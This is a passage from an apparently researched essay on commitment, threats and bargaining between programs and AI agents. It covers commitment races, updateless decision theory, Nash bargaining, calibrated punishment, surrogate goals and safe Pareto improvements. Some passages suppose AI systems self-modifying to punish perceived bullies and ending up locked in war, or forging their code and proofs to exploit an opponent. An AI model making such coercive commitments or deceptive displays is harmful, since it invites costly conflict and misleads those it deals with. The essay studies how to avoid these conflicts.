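The effect doesn't depend on UDT. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can simulate the other. In the following example, the row player's payoff comes first:

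| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The column player does better with "left" whatever the row player does, so without simulation the only equilibrium is "down, left", and the row player gets 2. If the row player can simulate the column player for free, there is a second equilibrium in which the column player chooses "right" and the row player finds this out and responds with "up". The row player then gets 1 and the column player gets 2. Simulation can therefore hurt the player who uses it, even when it is free and voluntary.

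If the row player were rewarded for simulating, it would always do so, and only the second equilibrium would remain. The simulated player then effectively moves first. In the cheat-and-punish game, B therefore gets 0 if A simulates B, but −3 if B simulates A.

Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always makes its best reply to what it finds, so it never carries out a threat that would lower its own payoff. B's loss depends on this assumption. If B simulated A, found that A always cheats, and punished A anyway, A would gain nothing by being easy to predict.

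### Commitment races

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what may happen when several agents understand the advantage of being the one that others adapt to. Kokotajlo considers agents that choose solely by expected consequences and don't care how their present situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they usually give in to credible threats. Such agents want to commit as early as possible.

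"Early" here refers to how little an agent has learned about the other when it commits, not to clock time. If A commits today after simulating the policy that B will adopt next week, B's commitment is the earlier one.

The danger is that both authors may commit before either learns about the other. With the usual payoffs, neither has to be reckless to do so. By the earlier thresholds, always cheating is worthwhile if A's author expects more than 60 per cent of B programs to relent, and always punishing is worthwhile if B's author expects more than 25 per cent of A programs to adapt. If each author expects 70 per cent of opponents to adapt, both submit stubborn programs and the result is (−3, −4).

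Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as a reasonable demand. When they meet many years later, each regards the other as a bully, and they are locked into war.

One objection is that capable agents would see this coming and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit applies before they have thought it through. Like players in the Centipede game, they would do better together if they waited, but each can gain by acting sooner. Another objection is that costly fights are rare among people. He answers that people find it hard to bind themselves, while a program can do so by changing its code. He describes a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she could have committed to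 it. He thinks the problem could be serious, but isn't certain.

In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that superintelligent AI systems avoid simulating the other side until they have made their own commitments. Four days after posting it, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim was only that the proposal might prevent a disaster if both sides race and their commitments overlap a little.

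### Logical time

Abram Demski (2018) introduced the term "logical time" for this kind of order in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*. Suppose a chess player imagines moving her bishop, sees that she would lose, and leaves it where it is. The real game comes later in logical time because it depends on the imagined one. Predicting someone is an attempt to be logically later than they are. Two agents that try to predict each other are competing to be later, although in a game like Chicken it may be better to be earlier.

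Demski offers logical time as an aid to intuition and doesn't try to define it precisely. In one simple model, a program proves theorems in a fixed order, and a fact's logical time is the point at which the program proves it. The model works less well when two agents use different proof systems, because a stronger system can have a short proof of something that a weaker one proves late or never. An agent with the weaker system may then think that the predictor's answer comes before its own choice, and fail to see that its choice influences the answer.

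Logical time also makes a one-shot game look less isolated. Before choosing, A can examine simpler versions of the game, including ones where both players have less time to think. If the Bs in those games punish cheating, A has some evidence about how the B it now faces will respond. B's response to cheating then works a little like a reputation, even though the players have never met.

But this doesn't settle which equilibrium A and B should expect. Almost any outcome of a repeated game can be stable if the players care enough about later rounds (the folk theorem). The simpler Bs might all have punished, or the simpler As might all have cheated until the Bs gave up. So B may want to teach A that it punishes while A is trying to teach B that cheating can't be deterred.

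### Fixing a policy before learning

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that UDT exchanges one risk for another, though it might seem to escape the race because it chooses a policy as if it hadn't yet observed anything. An agent that adapts to what it learns can avoid a crash, but others can exploit its willingness to adapt. A driver who goes straight only if the other driver swerves will lose to anyone who knows this and goes straight. An agent that doesn't adapt can't be exploited this way, but it keeps acting on whatever it believed when it fixed its policy.

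The risk begins before the agent simulates anyone, because thinking about an opponent's incentives already gives it some idea of what the opponent will do. An agent that is worried about being exploited may therefore commit while it still knows very little. If two such agents each expect the other to yield, neither yields. Demski has described this contest as a race to make the most uninformed decision.

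Soto argued that an agent cannot avoid this problem by learning everything first and then choosing which information to use, because that choice also needs a rule. If the rule depends on what the agent has learned, an opponent can exploit that dependence, and if not, the agent has again fixed its policy in advance. He concluded that no general rule determines which information to respond to, since this depends on the agent's prior beliefs.

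He also did not expect greater intelligence to remove the difficulty. A more intelligent agent finds it easier to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of itself. Agents that get better at cooperating may also get better at finding ways to take a larger share.

Yudkowsky replied that an agent afraid of information didn't match his understanding of updatelessness. As he understands it, an updateless agent responds to what it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant unless an opponent would punish it just for knowing something, even though punishing left that opponent worse off. B can therefore simulate A, discover that A always cheats, and still punish if its policy requires it, so B does no worse than if it had never looked.

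This is a good answer to the puzzle about computing power. The stronger player there is harmed by how it changes its response after the calculation, which a different policy could prevent. Soto accepted the point and said he had been caricaturing updateless agents when he described them as scared of information. They have to decide in advance whether their later acts should depend on what they learn. Agents with different priors may decide this differently and still clash.

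The reply does not refute that part of his argument. A's author can follow the same advice as B's. If A's author thinks most Bs will relent, always cheating will look like the best policy, and an updateless A will stick to it even after discovering that this B punishes. Both players then learn the truth about each other before acting and still end up at (−3, −4).

In another exchange, Yudkowsky said that commitment races arise only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed, and that a sane agent can respond to an unfair demand so that the opponent is no better off for making it. Dai said he had been thinking about the problem since 2009 without much progress, and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that he couldn't resolve a basic difficulty, and said he had been describing properties a solution should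 have. Kokotajlo was somewhat more hopeful, because an agent that expects many opponents to refuse exploitation, even when refusing leaves them worse off, has less reason to commit to exploiting them.

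## How could the two agents bargain over cheating and punishment?

In the 2009 exchange, one participant suggested that A and B could bargain over the probability that A cheats and B lets it go. If the rules forbade random choices, the players could use their logical uncertainty instead, for example by letting A cheat only if some digit of pi that neither has calculated is a 7.

Suppose A cheats with probability q and B never punishes. A's expected payoff is 2q and B's is −3q, so the possible bargains run from (0, 0), where A never cheats, to (2, −3), where A always cheats. Each is Pareto-efficient, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse. The total payoff is highest when q is 0, because B loses 3 for every 2 that A gains, but A has no reason to care about the total.

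### Which bargains can programs keep?

Tennenholtz proves a folk theorem for one-shot games between programs. Program equilibria can produce exactly the feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it can guarantee itself. A player's guarantee is the most it can get when its opponent tries only to minimize the player's payoff.

If B punishes all cheating, A's best reply is to leave B alone, which gives A 0, the lowest payoff B can hold A to. If A always cheats, B's best reply is to relent, which gives B −3, the lowest payoff A can hold B to. The guarantees are therefore 0 for A and −3 for B. Every q from 0 to 1 gives both agents at least this much, so every such bargain is a possible program equilibrium.

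The earlier program that compares texts can keep such a bargain if, when the texts are identical, it now cheats with probability q as A and relents as B. An author who submits a different program still gets at most 0 as A, or at most −3 as B.

The theorem also allows wasteful bargains. In one, A cheats 15 times in 17 and B punishes two-fifths of the cheating, which gives A a payoff of 0 and B a payoff of −3. Both would do better if A cheated half the time and B never punished. Reading each other's code lets the players keep a bargain but doesn't determine which one they make.

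It also doesn't protect B if A's displayed code is false. Suppose the players agree on a q of 0.3, but A runs a program that always cheats. B sees A act only once, so if A cheats, B can't tell which program A is running. A public random draw would help. If A may cheat only when a number drawn from 1 to 100 is 30 or lower, B can punish cheating at any higher number without knowing A's program. Even with the draw, B averages −3.7 if A always cheats.

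### What happens if they fail to agree?

In 1950, John Nash proposed the best-known rule for choosing a bargain. The rule starts from the disagreement point, the payoffs the players get if bargaining fails. For each possible bargain, we multiply the two players' gains over that point. The rule selects the bargain with the largest product.

Suppose that if bargaining fails, A cheats and B punishes. A bargain then gains A 2q + 3 and gains B 4 − 3q. The product is 12 − q − 6q², which is largest when q is 0. If B would relent instead, the disagreement point is (2, −3), and any q below 1 would leave A worse off than no agreement. A third possibility is to use the payoffs that the players can guarantee themselves, in which case the product is 6q(1 − q) and the rule splits the range in half:

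| If bargaining fails | Disagreement point | Nash's choice of q | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheats and B punishes | −3, −4 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| A cheats and B relents | 2, −3 | 1 | 2, −3 |
| Each gets only its guarantee | 0, −3 | 1/2 | 1, −1.5 |

B gets everything it wants if its threat is real, and A gets everything it wants if the threat is empty. The earlier dispute over whether B would punish is now a dispute over the disagreement point. If A and B disagree about that point, they can both apply Nash's rule correctly and still get different values of q.

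In a Nash bargain, unlike in the original game, a harsher punishment for A can help B. B's own payoff from punishing matters too. If punishing left B with −10 instead of −4, A would cheat 92 per cent of the time under the rule. B could bring q back to 0 by finding a punishment that left A with −7.

In 1953 Nash extended his theory to players who bind themselves to threats before they bargain. With the usual payoffs, B would threaten to punish every time, and q would be 0 whatever A threatened. But this assumes that B can bind itself and that A will take B's threat into account when bargaining. If B mistakes a program that always cheats for one that bargains, B must carry out its threat and gets −4.

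### Punishing just often enough

B can reduce this loss by punishing only as often as needed to deter A, which is just over 40 per cent of the time. If B punishes 41 per cent of the time, A expects −0.05 from cheating, so an A that responds to incentives does not cheat. Against an A that cheats anyway, B expects −3.41 instead of the −4 it would get by always punishing.

Yudkowsky used the same idea in a solution to the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. If the second player thinks $5 each is fair but is offered $4, it should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer, who would keep $6, then expects slightly less than the $5 it would get from a fair offer. If the offer is only $1, the second player should accept slightly less than 5/9 of the time. The proposer can't gain on average by making an unfair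 offer, but the players still reach a deal most of the time.

Mikhail Samin extended this to threats in general. He considers a game of Chicken in which each driver gets −100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 2. If one driver instead commits to going straight, the other should swerve 97 per cent of the time. The committed driver then expects 1.85, less than the fair 2. The other driver expects about −4, much better than the −100 it would get by never swerving.

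B gives in by relenting. If B thinks the fair outcome is no cheating, it should relent slightly less than 60 per cent of the time, which is the policy above. If it thinks A deserves a payoff of 1, it needs to punish only slightly more than 20 per cent of the cheating that goes beyond the fair bargain.

Under Samin's scheme, an agent should respond to what its opponent does and ignore how the opponent decides, so it should treat a stone with "threat" written on it like any other opponent. B's policy therefore stays the same if B is wrong about A's algorithm. Even if B mistakenly thinks A can be deterred, B loses less than it would by always punishing.

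B has to be right about A's payoffs. Suppose B thinks A gains 2 from unpunished cheating, but A actually gains 3. If B punishes 41 per cent of the time, A still has an expected gain of 0.54, so A cheats, and B gets −3.41 on average instead of the −3 it would get by never punishing. B should therefore punish more often than its estimate requires. If one A in ten cheats regardless, punishing 60 per cent of the time instead of 41 lowers B's average payoff by only about 0.02, and deters any A that would gain less than 4.5 from unpunished cheating. For opponents whose payoffs are unknown, Samin recommends not giving in at all.

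Agents may also disagree about what is fair. Suppose B thinks A should never cheat, while A thinks the fair bargain is a q of 1/2, which gives B −1.5. A regards B's policy as an unfair demand, so it cheats about 45 per cent of the time, just often enough to leave B with slightly less than −1.5. B punishes 41 per cent of the cheating. A ends up with about 0 and B with about −1.5. Either player's idea of a fair bargain would have been better for one of them and no worse for the other, but the result is still far better than (−3, −4).

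This moderate result requires both players to use the scheme. One critic objected that an agent who commits to a fair policy has no good reason to be confident that its opponent will choose a best response, since the agent itself refuses to adjust to the opponent's policy.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach is to leave the agents' demands unchanged but reduce the harm when those demands conflict. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change in how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. They don't have to agree about what is fair or who would have won.

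The idea began with surrogate goals. Oesterheld proposed them in 2016 while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, according to the center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post the following year. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, he suggests that an agent add a "meaningless" goal to its existing goals, in the hope that threats will target the new one instead.

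For example, A's author could make A dislike a red lamp as much as it dislikes punishment. B could then threaten to switch on the lamp. A would cheat exactly as often as under the original threat. If the threat failed, B would switch on the lamp, which wouldn't lower its payoff, and get −3 instead of −4. A's author, who doesn't care about lamps, would get 2 instead of −3.

A renegotiation program works differently. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, illustrate it with two people who have to agree on one of three times for a meeting. The first time gives them payoffs of 3 and 1, the second 1 and 3, and the third 1 each. If they choose different times, they don't meet and both get 0. Suppose each submits a program that insists on its owner's favourite time. A renegotiation program keeps this demand but adds a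 second stage:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it acts on its original instructions.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs followed their original instructions.
3. It looks up what it would accept in place of that outcome, and what the other program would accept.
4. If the two proposals match, it plays its part in the new outcome. Otherwise it acts on its original instructions.

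If both programs propose the third time whenever they clash, their owners get 1 each instead of 0.

The programs still have to propose the same replacement, which can bring back the original bargaining problem. If A always cheats and B always punishes, the result is (−3, −4). Both would like to avoid this, but A may propose (2, −3) and B (0, 0). DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap.

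They prove that, under certain assumptions, neither player has a reason to object to a set of outcomes that guarantees both players at least their worst payoff in any efficient outcome. In the cheat-and-punish game, those payoffs are 0 for A and −3 for B. A can safely accept any outcome that gives B exactly −3 and A at least 0, because B would get −3 anyway by giving in completely. Likewise, B can safely accept any outcome that gives A exactly 0 and B at least −3. The two sets overlap at (0, −3), which a lottery over the game's outcomes can produce. A's payoff from a clash is then 3 higher than before, and B's is 1 higher.

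B still punishes A about 35 per cent of the time in the lottery that gives (0, −3). Both players could do better, but DiGiovanni and colleagues show that their argument can't guarantee more. If A offered B something better than B could get by giving in, B would have a reason to hold out for it.

### When would the players accept one?

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The players choose their programs independently, and each program can read the other exactly. The players must be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. A program that doesn't renegotiate has to treat a renegotiation program just as it would treat that program's original instructions. Finally, if A adds the safe outcomes to its set, B must not respond by withdrawing other outcomes that A would have liked.

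But the players may be wrong about each other's programs. Player B may have expected A's program to give in, and found that it always cheats. If both programs renegotiate in the required way, B still gets at least −3. The proposal therefore works even if B predicted A's algorithm wrongly, but not if B's program misreads that algorithm, because it has to check that A's program really renegotiates.

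A player might also demand more because it expects the SPI to reduce the harm from any conflict. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It also reports a flaw that Lukas Finnveden found in the 2024 construction, which is that the program offers its fallback even to opponents that bargain more aggressively because the fallback exists.

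This could be serious in the cheat-and-punish game. Without a fallback, A's author gains by submitting a program that always cheats only if more than 60 per cent of B programs will relent. If every clash instead leads to (0, −3), A risks nothing by insisting on cheating, so even a small chance that B will relent makes insisting worthwhile. An A that would have left B alone may now insist, and if they clash, B's payoff falls from 0 to −3. DiGiovanni thinks B could avoid this by making its offer conditional on A not bargaining harder, but hasn't yet confirmed formally that this works.

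The agenda considers two conditions that B might set before taking part. Under participation independence, A's demands must be the same as if B had refused to take part. Under foreknowledge independence, they must be the same as if A had known in advance that B would refuse. Suppose A's author submits a program that cheats whether or not B renegotiates, but chose it only because most Bs renegotiate. This program meets the first condition but fails the second. To apply the second condition, B would need to know what A's author would have done with different beliefs, which A's code may not reveal.

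Surrogate goals raise the same difficulty. A's author loses nothing when B switches on the lamp, so the author would like A to cheat more often. B would then do better to keep its original threat. Oesterheld's answer, which the agenda discusses, is to give A the surrogate goal first and leave all later decisions about cheating to A. Because A itself dislikes the lamp, it has no reason to take the threat lightly.

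Oesterheld also pointed out that although an SPI may be better for everyone than some default way of playing, it doesn't follow that anyone should choose it, since a third option might be better still. Suppose the default is a clash with payoffs (−3, −4), and the SPI replaces these with (0, −3). A's author might prefer to reject both and submit a program that cheats only if B would relent. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to solve this problem by constructing an improvement on any program a player might consider, so that the argument doesn't depend on a special default.

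The centre also worries that AI systems, or the people in charge of them, will make hasty commitments that rule out SPIs later. In *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026), DiGiovanni describes plans to test whether AI models recommend such commitments.

### Payments and contracts

If the players can sign binding contracts, they can change the game without reading each other's code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that an outsider such as a court could check afterwards. The players first play a "token game", in which their moves have no direct effect. A contract specifies what they must actually do for each result. If the token game has the same strategic structure as the original, the players should play it the same way, so a contract that improves every result is an SPI.

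In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) work out when such contracts exist. To keep the game's structure the same, a contract may only stretch, shrink or shift each player's payoffs, as when we convert temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Their results imply that no such contract can improve the cheat-and-punish game if the players can't pay each other. Both (0, 0) and (2, −3) are efficient, so the contract has to leave both unchanged, which means it can't change any other payoffs either.

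With payments, an improvement exists, but it helps only B:

| Result of the token game | Original payoffs | Best payoffs under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't cheat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A cheats, B relents | 2, −3 | 2, −2 |
| A cheats, B punishes | −3, −4 | −3, −2.67 |

In the second row, A doesn't actually cheat, and B pays A 2 instead, which saves B the extra loss of 1. In the last row, A must still lose as much under the contract as before, or it would play the token game differently. The players can arrange this by carrying out the real cheating and punishment with 81 per cent probability and having A pay B 0.57.

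All B's losses shrink by a third, so B's incentives don't change. The contract can't help A because A's payoff for not cheating has to stay at 0, which lies between its best and worst payoffs. Stretching or shrinking A's payoffs around 0 would improve one of those and worsen the other.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also suggest selling the savings to an outsider. A and B promise never to cheat or punish in reality, and to pay the outsider whatever the token result would have wasted. The payment is 0 if A holds back, 1 if A cheats and B relents, and 7 if B punishes. A and B also make payments between themselves so that each ends up with its original payoff. If the outsider expects unpunished cheating 20 per cent of the time and punishment 10 per cent of the time, the promise is worth 0.9 to the outsider. A and B can sell it for that amount and gain 0.45 each, whatever the result.

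These contracts work even if B is wrong about A's algorithm, because the court enforces them and B does not need to predict what A will do. But they assume that A plays the token game as it would have played the original. If A's program would demand a payment but would not have cheated, B may lose 2 by signing when it would otherwise have lost nothing.

### When A has private information

So far, B has usually known A's payoffs. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that the two sides often won't know how attractive a threat against the surrogate goal is compared with the original threat. A threatener may know better than its target how much it would lose by carrying out a threat.

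The cheat-and-punish game has a similar problem if A may be insured against punishment. Suppose that one A in ten is insured and gets 1 even if B punishes it. An insured A always cheats, so punishing it deters nothing and only lowers A's payoff from 2 to 1 and B's from −3 to −4. Both would prefer that B not punish. But if B spared every A that said it was insured, uninsured As would say so too.

A could offer proof, but the proof might reveal too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the brink of war. One has a strong army and could avoid the war by proving it. But the inspectors who confirmed its strength would also discover a weak point that the other country could attack, so the strong country keeps them out and the two countries fight.

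In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each program reveals its private information only to programs that will reveal theirs and follow an agreed plan. If a program departs from the plan, the others punish it and reveal nothing to it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove another folk theorem for this setting, in which any feasible payoffs can arise in equilibrium if each player expects at least its guarantee, given its private information. For example, A's program could prove that A is insured, but only if B's program is committed to relenting towards insured opponents and using the information for nothing else. If all uninsured As are deterred, B's average payoff rises from −0.4 to −0.3.

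In their model, chance determines what each player privately knows. But if A's author can choose to buy insurance, and B spares insured opponents, every author has a reason to buy it. B then faces the same problem as when it spared programs that always cheat, and may do better to punish insured opponents too.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe programs that carry out such plans by running each other, as the ε-grounded FairBot does. B then doesn't have to identify A's algorithm exactly, but accepts a small risk of exploitation. If the chance of cooperating immediately is 1 per cent, an opponent that departs from the plan can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

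But B still has to know that the program it runs is the one that controls A. If A can forge both its code and its proof of insurance, B relents and gets −3, just as if it had never made a threat. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that showing the code could give away the secret before the other side has agreed to anything. They suggest placing copies of both agents in a sealed box, where they can inspect each other and report only what their commitments allow. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on anything else. They warn that neural networks from different developers may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless the developers have planned for it.
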